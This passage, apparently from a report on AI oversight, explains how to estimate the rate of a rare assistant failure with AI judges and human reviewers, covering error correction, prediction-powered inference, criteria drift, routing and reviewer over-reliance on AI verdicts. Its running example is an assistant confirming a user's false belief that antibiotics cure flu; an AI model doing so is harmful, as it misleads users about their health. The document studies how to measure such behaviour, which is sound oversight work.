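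However the developer draws the sample, conversations from the same user are not independent. Someone convinced that antibiotics cure flu may bring it up ten times, and ten bad conversations from one person are weaker evidence about the general rate than ten from ten people. An ordinary margin of error is calculated as if the conversations were independent, so it comes out too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, dealt with a similar problem by resampling. The researchers recalculated their result 10,000 times, each time drawing 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping everything from a paper together. They took the margin from the spread of the 10,000 results. The developer could resample users in the same way.

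### What false flags do to a rare behaviour

Even when an AI judge can read every conversation, researchers still need a representative sample with human labels, because judges disagree widely about rare behaviour. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) ran four automatic detectors of psychological risk factors on the same 10,066 assistant responses from WildChat. One flagged 0.4% and another 3.8%. The researchers do not claim that either figure is the true rate, since they had no such sample.

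Suppose the developer's judge has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of bad conversations, and 99% specificity, meaning it does not flag 99% of clean ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 bad conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones. About 8% of these 10,890 flags are correct, and the flag rate of 1.09% is nearly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

Raising specificity would help much more than raising sensitivity. If the judge caught every bad conversation, there would be 100 more flags, and most flags would still be mistakes. If specificity rose to 99.9%, the total would fall to about 1,900 flags, and almost half would be correct. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

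The flag rate is also nearly useless for detecting a rise in bad conversations. If their number doubled to 2,000, flags would rise by only 8%. Flags would rise slightly more than that if specificity fell from 99% to 98.9%, which could happen if users started asking about different things.

### Correcting the flag rate

If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the flag rate to the true rate. Flags come from bad conversations that the judge catches and clean ones that it flags by mistake:

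flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flag rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing by the bracket gives the corrected rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.001. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity.

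For a rare behaviour, that uncertainty makes the estimate useless. Suppose people check 1,000 clean conversations to measure specificity. On average, the judge will have wrongly flagged 10 of them. If it flagged 8, the measured specificity would be 99.2%, and the formula would give about 3,200 bad conversations a week. If it flagged 12, the formula would give a negative number. Either result could easily occur by chance. To get the rate right to within 20%, people would have to check about 1.2 million clean conversations, more than the assistant has in a week.

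The formula subtracts one number from another almost equal to it. The flag rate is 1.089% and false flags account for 0.999%, so a small error in the second figure can be larger than the difference. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, because Lee and colleagues' variance formula weights it by the squared bad share (one in a million), while it weights uncertainty about specificity by the squared clean share (almost 1).

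Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes checking the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, before trusting a corrected estimate. The closer it is to zero, the more the division magnifies any error. This is a sensible test for common behaviours, but the behaviour here is so rare that the correction fails even though the invented judge scores an excellent 0.89 out of 1.

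Asking the judge several times, or using several judges, doesn't solve the problem either, because models can make the same mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that any number of AI verdicts alone cannot determine the true rate. Assumptions about the judges can only narrow the range of possible rates. If the developer were confident that specificity was at least 99% and sensitivity at least 80%, a flag rate of 1.09% would be compatible with any true rate from 0.09% to 1.4%.

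### Checking flagged and unflagged conversations separately

The developer can avoid measuring specificity by having people check a random sample of the flagged conversations. Suppose they read 500 of the 10,890 and find that 41 actually show the behaviour. That is 8.2%, so about 890 of all the flagged conversations show it. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the number is probably between 660 and 1,190.

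This count leaves out the bad conversations that the judge missed, so people also read 5,000 of the 989,110 unflagged ones. If they find no bad conversations in that sample, the true rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000 (statisticians call this the "rule of three"), or about 590 misses in total. The judge in the example misses 100, but people could not use this check to distinguish it from a judge that misses 590 and catches only 60% of the bad conversations.

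Most of the uncertainty comes from the misses, because the unflagged pile is 91 times as large as the flagged one. Each real case found among the 500 flagged conversations adds about 22 to the estimate, while a single miss found among the 5,000 unflagged ones would add nearly 200. If the whole unflagged pile contains 100 misses, there is a 60% chance that reviewers find none. Reading more conversations reduces the uncertainty slowly. To estimate the misses to within 20%, reviewers would need to find about 100 of them, which is as many as the pile contains.

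Making the judge flag conversations more readily does not solve this problem. The judge would miss fewer bad conversations, but the developer could not prove it, because 5,000 checks of the unflagged conversations still could not rule out more than 500 misses. The developer would do better to group the unflagged conversations by the judge's confidence and read more of the doubtful ones, as Liu does with videos, although the bad conversations that the judge confidently passed would still be the hardest to count.

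These estimates depend on people recognising bad conversations when they read them, which they may often fail to do when such conversations are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, far more than when half of the images did. Taking the majority verdict of seven students increased the share missed. If three reviewers each independently spot only 40% of cases, a majority of them will spot about 35%, because each reviewer is more likely to miss a case than to spot it.

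Reading conversations differs from sorting cells, but bad conversations are much rarer among the unflagged than cancerous cells were in that experiment. If reviewers overlook half of the bad conversations they read, finding none in 5,000 would be compatible with almost 1,200 among all the unflagged conversations. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where workers received feedback on some of the images. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The developer could mix known bad conversations into the reviewers' queue and tell them how they did on those. This would also show how many real cases the reviewers overlook.

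### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have developed a more general way to combine many AI verdicts with a few human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average AI verdict over a large set and subtract the AI's average error, measured on a smaller set that people have also labelled. For a mean, such as the share of bad conversations, the estimate is:

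estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the judge's verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 for none, and Y is the human label. The first sum runs over N conversations that only the judge has read, and the second over n random conversations that people have also read. In the running example, the judge flags 1.09% of the million conversations. If people label 10,000 random conversations, we would expect the judge to flag about 109 of them and people to find about 10 bad. The judge's average error is therefore 99 in 10,000, or 0.99%, and the estimate is 1.09% − 0.99% = 0.10%.

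The method needs no separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and it works however biased the judge is. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the formula for a mean is the difference estimator, an old tool from survey sampling. They extended the idea to many other quantities and proved that the confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions.

A valid interval can still be wide. The 95% margin of error is:

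1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

With human labels alone it is:

1.96 × √(variance of Y / n)

When N is very large, the second term under the first root almost disappears, so using the judge helps only if its errors vary less than the labels themselves. For a rare yes-or-no behaviour, this means the judge must make fewer mistakes in total than there are bad conversations. The invented judge makes 10,090 mistakes (9,990 false flags and 100 misses), and there are 1,000 bad conversations. By the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), prediction-powered inference would have ten times the variance of an estimate that ignores the judge. With the same sensitivity, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.91% to break even.

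The same judge would be very useful for a common behaviour. If the assistant gave mixed answers in 30% of conversations, using the judge's verdicts would make each human label as informative as almost six human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) keeps the judge from making the estimate worse by multiplying its verdicts by a number, λ, which the analyst chooses to minimise the variance. If the verdicts are worthless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. In the running example the best λ is about 0.08, so each flag counts as 8% of a bad conversation, and the variance is only 7% lower than with human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels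 a study needs, and warns that treating AI verdicts as human labels leads researchers to collect too few human labels.

Which conversations people read matters much more. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the running example when people label 5,500 conversations and the true figure is 1,000 a week.

| How the developer uses 5,500 human labels | Margin of error, in conversations a week |
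|---|---|
| Random sample, corrected with sensitivity and specificity | ± 3,000 |
| Random sample, plain prediction-powered inference | ± 2,650 |
| Random sample, human labels only | ± 840 |
| Random sample, tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 800 |
| 500 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations, weighted | ± 380 |

These margins are rough because each sample contains so few bad conversations, but their order is clear. For a behaviour this rare, the AI judge is most useful for choosing which conversations people read. Even in the last row, the unflagged conversations contribute slightly more than half of the variance, although they receive ten times as many labels as the flagged ones.

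### When a correction no longer applies

Chen and colleagues prove that the older formula, which uses sensitivity and specificity, has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference when the human labels come from a random sample of the same conversations. Lee and colleagues defend the older formula for other cases, such as when a company labelled its conversations months ago or deliberately collected many bad ones to study the judge's mistakes. The judge's average error then differs between the labelled set and current traffic, because it depends on the share of conversations that are bad. In a simulation where only the true rate differed between the two sets, prediction-powered inference was biased and the older formula was not.

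This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on bad and clean conversations in both sets. Fiedler shows that this assumption can fail badly when researchers compare two models. He had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In the worst case, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct order. He recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, at least until they prove stable, although this reduces the number of labels that reuse saves.

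The same caution applies to users who decline human review. If the behaviour is more common in their conversations, the judge's average error on conversations that people are allowed to review does not carry over to them. Its sensitivity and specificity carry over only if it classifies both groups' conversations equally well.

Whether the correction is worth making depends on how common the behaviour is. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a better estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Pinterest usually reports its AI labels uncorrected, and applies the formula when false positives reach about a tenth of the measured rate or when bias could be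 mistaken for a real trend. In the running example, false positives make up more than nine-tenths of the measured rate.

### When reviewers change the rubric

The calculations so far assume the human labels are correct, but people's idea of what counts can shift while they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They asked nine people who build products with language models to try a tool for writing automatic checks. Most worked on a task where a model picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The participants marked answers as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

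The participants needed criteria to mark the answers, but they worked those criteria out by marking. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some added a criterion when they came across a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided after seeing more answers that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier marks. Another knowingly marked an acceptable answer as bad to stay consistent with previous marks.

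The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it cannot show how long criteria keep shifting. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because new outputs keep raising new cases. Even a modest shift would affect the developer's estimate. For example, partway through the 500 flagged conversations, reviewers might decide that the assistant may call a false belief "understandable" before correcting it. If 10 of the 41 real cases fit that description, applying the new reading throughout would lower the estimate from 890 to 675, even though the assistant had not changed. If reviewers applied it only from that point on, the estimate would fit neither definition.

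The developer therefore needs to settle the rubric before counting. Reviewers can first read a pilot batch, argue about the difficult cases and rewrite the rubric as often as they like. The developer then gives the rubric a version number, discards the pilot labels and starts the count on a fresh sample. If a new kind of case appears during the count, reviewers can label it by the existing wording and note the problem for the next version.

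When the definition of the behaviour changes, someone has to relabel the old conversations before anyone compares figures across versions. A narrower definition can only turn bad conversations into clean ones, so reviewers need to reread just the 41 real cases. A broader one could turn clean conversations into bad ones, so they would have to reread the other 5,459 as well. The original sample is still usable in both cases, because its weights depend on how the developer picked each conversation, not on its label. The AI judge also needs the new definition, and its error rates need measuring again.

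A developer can relabel older samples only if it has kept them. Dobi and colleagues store each day's sampled items with their weights, the AI's labels, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model that produced those labels. They periodically relabel older samples so that the figures remain comparable. To do the same, the developer of an assistant would have to keep private conversations. If it deletes them after a month to protect users, it can apply a new rubric only to the most recent month, and the older figures will still reflect the old definition.

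## Dividing judgments between AI and human reviewers

Once the developer has settled the rubric, it has to choose whether the AI judge or a person decides each case. It also has to choose what that person sees of the AI's work, which could be nothing, some relevant web pages, or a finished verdict with reasons. These choices are separate, so a system can let the AI decide nine cases in ten and still hide all the AI's output from the people who decide the rest.

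Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same material to test both dividing cases between AI and human reviewers and having AI help the human reviewers. They call the first "hybridization", or more plainly routing, and the second "rater assistance", or simply assistance.

### An AI fact-checker and 1,918 sentences

The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, about phosphorus and nitrogen in lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labelled every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

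The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained on human-written demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported the claim, and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were accurate.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the outputs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The AI's verdict was the majority answer, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that answer. If 20 of 33 runs returned "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5. The scores matched the AI's real accuracy fairly well, but they measure consistency, so an AI that makes the same mistake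 in every run gets a confidence of 1.

### Letting confidence decide who judges

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers, judging without help, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which is still below the AI.) Jain and colleagues then combined the two by keeping the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and using the crowd's majority verdict everywhere else, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

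The whole gain comes from the 280 sentences that went to people. The AI had 60.5% of them right, or about 169. The crowd had 71.3% right, or about 200. That is 30 more correct verdicts, and 30 out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points, which is the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%. In general:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy, both on those cases)

Here the gain in accuracy from routing is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. Routing works if people are better than the AI on the cases they receive, even if they are worse overall. They were better on those cases because the sentences the AI was unsure about gave them less trouble. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the crowd about 82% (or 87%, on the appendix's figure), so sending those to people as well would have lowered accuracy.

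After routing, about 206 sentences still had the wrong verdict. The crowd misjudged roughly 80 of these, and the AI misjudged 125 that nobody reviewed because it was confident in its verdicts. Even if the crowd had judged all 280 of its sentences correctly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This probably makes the 89.3% slightly too high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the finding does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

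Routing needs some changes before it can work in the running example, where accuracy is a poor guide. A judge that passed every conversation as clean would be 99.9% accurate and useless. Sending the least confident 14.6% of verdicts to people would also mean reading 146,000 conversations a week, which would keep more than 180 people busy full-time. It makes more sense to treat flags and passes differently. Only 8% of the invented judge's 10,890 weekly flags are right, so almost any attentive reviewer will do better than the judge on them. Reading them all would take about 545 hours, or 14 full-time people. Of the 989,110 conversations that the judge passes, only 100 are bad, and a reviewer who wrongly condemned even 1 in 1,000 of them would make matters worse. The developer would therefore send people every flag, however confident the judge was, and accept its passes apart from a sample for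 checking. (Reading every flag, rather than a sample, matters only if each one leads to some action.)

### What the reviewer sees

The AI has already done some research on the sentences that go to people, and it seems wasteful to throw this away. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing this research to reviewers, each with its own group of about 72 crowd workers, and a tenth group worked unassisted. Some groups saw only the AI's search results. Others also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, its confidence, or some combination of these. One group saw a "debate", which paired an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with one that it was not. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI's output could mislead them.

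Only search results with selected evidence and no verdict clearly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table compares this assistance with no assistance and with a fuller version, and separates the sentences where the AI's verdict was right from those where it was wrong.

| What reviewers saw | Reviewers' accuracy where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | On all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
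| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right. When it was wrong, over-reliance on the AI lowered reviewers' accuracy from the 61.5% they would have reached on their own to below 50%. The AI was right on 60% of the sentences, so the gain of about 15 points on those nearly cancelled out the loss of about 16 points on the rest. Showing only the evidence gave a smaller gain and no measurable loss.

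Crowd workers who saw the AI's verdict and confidence still over-relied on it, whether or not they also saw its reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design for high-stakes decisions, participants who could see the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow some wrong advice. One possible reason for the difference is that routing had already removed the confident cases from those the crowd workers reviewed. Every score they saw was between 50% and 75%, so the scores could do little to help them tell good advice from bad.

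Evidence from an AI can be harmless even when the AI's verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may often have been sound and that the AI made its mistake when reasoning from it. A reviewer who sees only the quotations can then draw a better conclusion. But the AI still chose the quotations, and a one-sided selection could mislead people even without a verdict.

Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor hurt reviewers, even though reviewers spent longest on them. The debate didn't help either. Reviewers who saw it scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They didn't over-rely on the debate, but they also didn't benefit when one side was right. This was a weak test of debate because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. The two outputs together were also twice as long as any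 other form of assistance, so many reviewers may have skipped them.

The result for evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, but the study tested nine forms of assistance. Even if none of them had any effect, at least one would produce a result that strong by chance up to a fifth of the time. The advantage also weakened in a follow-up where the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, and evidence no longer gave a statistically significant advantage overall. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on verdicts with reasons, so lack of effort is unlikely to fully explain it.

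Every form of assistance made reviewers slower than they were alone, and evidence was among the slowest. A developer who adopts it spends more reviewer time in exchange for accuracy.

### How much of the 91.3% comes from the evidence

Jain and colleagues report that routing combined with evidence reached 91.3%, the highest figure in their study, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted people. The difference is about 38 sentences. The evidence may not account for all of them, because the two groups of reviewers also differed in another way.

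The nine-way comparison had produced too few ratings per sentence for majority voting, so the researchers ran the evidence version again and opened it to everyone in their pool, including people who had taken part in earlier rounds. The 89.3% came from the first round, when the task was new. The researchers point out that part of the improvement could therefore come from practice, and they ran no unassisted group alongside to separate practice from the effect of the assistance.

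A later wave of experiments included one. Four groups, averaging 471 workers each, judged the sentences over the same period, and by then the pool had become much better at the task. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. With the threshold still at 0.62, the results were:

| What people saw on the 280 routed sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
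|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence now added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. All four arrangements still beat the AI alone (87.7%).

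Routing therefore has much firmer support than assistance. It improved on the AI in both waves, which used the same sentences but fresh ratings. Evidence helped inexperienced reviewers in one comparison and had no measurable effect on practised ones. The 91.3% and 90.3% figures are not strictly comparable, because the later wave also had fewer ratings per sentence, but the study does not show that practised reviewers need the evidence to reach about 90%.

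### Running the system for months

When an oversight system runs for months, its reviewers improve, and some leave and are replaced by beginners. A form of assistance that passed its test in January could therefore be useless to experienced reviewers by June but still help beginners. For this reason, Jain and colleagues call the combined advantage of people and AI a "moving target".

The developer can track the effect of assistance by always leaving some randomly chosen reviewers unassisted and comparing them with the rest on conversations whose correct labels it already knows. Detecting a drop like the one from 74.1% to 70.0% with reasonable certainty would take about 1,900 judgments in each group, even if every judgment were independent. At the later wave's pace of 13 ratings an hour, that is nearly 300 hours of work for the two groups together. A team that compares a few dozen judgments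 every month would probably miss such a drop.

The threshold needs the same attention. Below a confidence of 0.62, reviewers at one level of skill were more accurate than one particular AI on one kind of sentence. If the developer replaces the judge, the new model may give everything higher confidence scores, leaving almost nothing for people to review. If reviewers improve, the best threshold could rise, since they would be more accurate than the AI on more cases. In the later wave, the best threshold hardly moved and never went above 0.75, presumably because the AI was so accurate when it was confident.

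Little other research follows reviewers for long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most measured short-term performance on a task and few measured effects on patients or the wider system. Most of those studies reported benefits from combining people with AI, but they cannot show whether the benefits last.

### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

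The results for assistance fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine experiments that used different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

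When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad.

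In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments had a predetermined division of work between people and the AI. Routing is such a division. Combinations succeed when people are stronger than the AI, and routing picks out the cases where they are. Without routing, assisted reviewers in the DeepMind study did better than unassisted ones but never outperformed the AI.

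Most of these experiments used older and simpler AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new papers, extract the numbers and update the analysis. Its latest run, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. The findings are similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but other differences between the studies could explain this. The researchers audited the AI agents' work themselves, checking 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

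The earlier analysis found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference, whereas the later one linked explanations to better performance than people managed alone. A reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the earlier figures, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, may reconcile these findings. Explanations were associated with a gain from combining people and AI in studies where participants found out afterwards whether they had been right, and with a loss in studies where they did not. People may need to see an explanation fail a few times before they learn which ones to doubt. The evidence is tentative because the original experiments were not designed to vary feedback, but it gives the developer another reason to slip conversations with known labels into the queue and tell reviewers how they did.

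### People as a check on an AI critic

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to use AI to help people review realistic work. It reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then writes comments on what is wrong with the code. To train it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had caught it. This is much harder when an answer might contain any mistake or none.

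CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. It also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors then worked from a review already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. These teams wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The people lowered the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints, since they often deleted comments and less often added any.

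A person reviewing the invented judge's flags has much the same job as one reviewing bugs that an AI reports in code. Both throw out false alarms from an AI that looks at more than people can. Bugs are easier to check because a reviewer who doubts a report can run the program, while no such test can show whether an assistant endorsed a belief or merely sympathised with the person who held it.

McAleese and colleagues also tried their critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its criticism, and in 24% of cases they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who checked "flawless" answers without any criticism gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison suggests that the critic finds real errors, but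 it doesn't show how many. The 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading the criticism may also have led some reviewers to give a lower rating. Nobody can separate these effects without known correct answers.

### Suggestions where reviewers can reasonably disagree

Persuasion is harder to detect when a label depends partly on interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines in New York. Five workers labelled each excerpt, choosing from a list of themes such as "not wanting to get the virus" or "basing decisions on data". Some worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

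For the New York excerpts, 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested were ones that a majority of unassisted workers had chosen on their own. When workers could see the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how they appeared. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this influence. Workers felt more confident with suggestions but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, partly because they also had to answer a question about how useful the suggestions were.

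The shift changed what the labels appeared to show about the conversations. Unassisted workers found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 excerpts, while those who saw the suggestions as plain text found it in 19. The shift also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the human labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds the labels people chose and falls when it adds others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions, though its labels were the same in both comparisons.

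The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. Some workers may have noticed a theme only because the AI pointed it out, and these excerpts had no expert labels for comparison. But labels that depend on the AI's suggestions cannot serve as an independent check on the AI. Higher agreement among reviewers also stops being good evidence of a reliable rubric, because five people who follow the same suggestion will agree with each other.

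For a rare behaviour, persuading reviewers even slightly would badly distort the estimate. If plausible explanations led reviewers to confirm one in ten of the hypothetical judge's 9,990 false flags, they would add 999 false cases to the 900 real ones, and the measured rate would roughly double. The judge would also appear to be right on 17% of its flags instead of 8%.

In the running example, a reviewer has to judge whether antibiotics cure flu and whether the assistant's reply confirmed the belief that they do. The first question is factual, and evidence from reliable medical websites could help a reviewer who isn't sure. The second depends on how the reviewer reads the reply and the rubric. The results on fact-checking and subjective labels together suggest asking the two questions separately, showing sources for the factual one and no AI suggestion for the other, though none of these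 studies tested that arrangement.

### Asking for the reviewer's own verdict first

A common safeguard against over-reliance on AI is to have reviewers record their verdict before seeing the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that hides the AI's assessment until reviewers finish their own. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences and links each of the AI's points to a passage in the document. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the tool on one research paper but do not test whether this order improves reviewers' judgment.

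Other researchers have tested the effect of having people answer before they see the AI's findings, mostly in medicine. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) compared radiology sessions in which the AI's findings were visible from the start with sessions in which the radiologist had to give a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so the safeguard against bad advice also made them less likely to accept good advice. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is when one would be most useful.

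Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation is one example of a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explaining its recommendations did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when it made them perform better. The designs mainly helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking, and a developer that hires thousands of reviewers can't assume that most of them do.

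Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's weakens its influence but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates and then revised them after seeing an AI's. They gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own and moved towards it whether or not it was accurate, though more experienced pathologists moved less. In *First Impressions* (2026), by contrast, AI summaries of user reviews swayed readers most when they came before the reviews, and often changed nobody's opinion when they came after. Perhaps an opinion already formed is easier to defend than a numerical estimate, which people can adjust slightly without feeling that they have given in.

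In a larger example from scientific peer review, an AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews that people had already written for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments then updated their reviews. The paper also compares AI-written and human reviews for the following year's conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15, so a conference that had AI review papers first would risk losing much of the variety in what reviewers notice.

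Another remedy is to show the AI's reasoning as a series of steps and have the reviewer check each one. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that this helped on difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading, as long as people actually considered the steps. But a reviewer who misjudged one step might reject correct advice.

None of these remedies stops people from being influenced once they see the AI's verdict. The reviewer's initial verdict is valuable mainly because the developer can store it as a record of what the reviewer thought unaided. The developer can then use it to measure the AI judge's mistakes, and compare it with the final verdict to see how far the AI moved the reviewer and in which direction. This adds little time in the running example. Reading the 5,500 sampled conversations takes 275 hours. If reviewers look again only where they and the judge disagree,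 they would revisit little more than the 459 false alarms among the 500 flagged conversations, which at a minute each takes less than eight hours.

The initial verdict is independent only if the reviewer cannot guess the AI judge's. A reviewer who knows that a batch contains only flagged conversations already knows the judge's verdict on each one. The developer can hide these verdicts by mixing flagged and unflagged conversations in a single queue, but then bad conversations make up less than 1% of what reviewers read instead of 8%, and reviewers would probably overlook more of them, as in Epping and colleagues' experiments. Adding known bad conversations to the queue would counter this. Adding known clean ones that the judge had wrongly flagged would let the developer check reviewers' first and second verdicts against the right answer. If the second verdicts are better, the developer can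 use them to decide what to do about a conversation and keep the first ones for measuring the judge.

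## Choosing and combining crowd and expert reviewers

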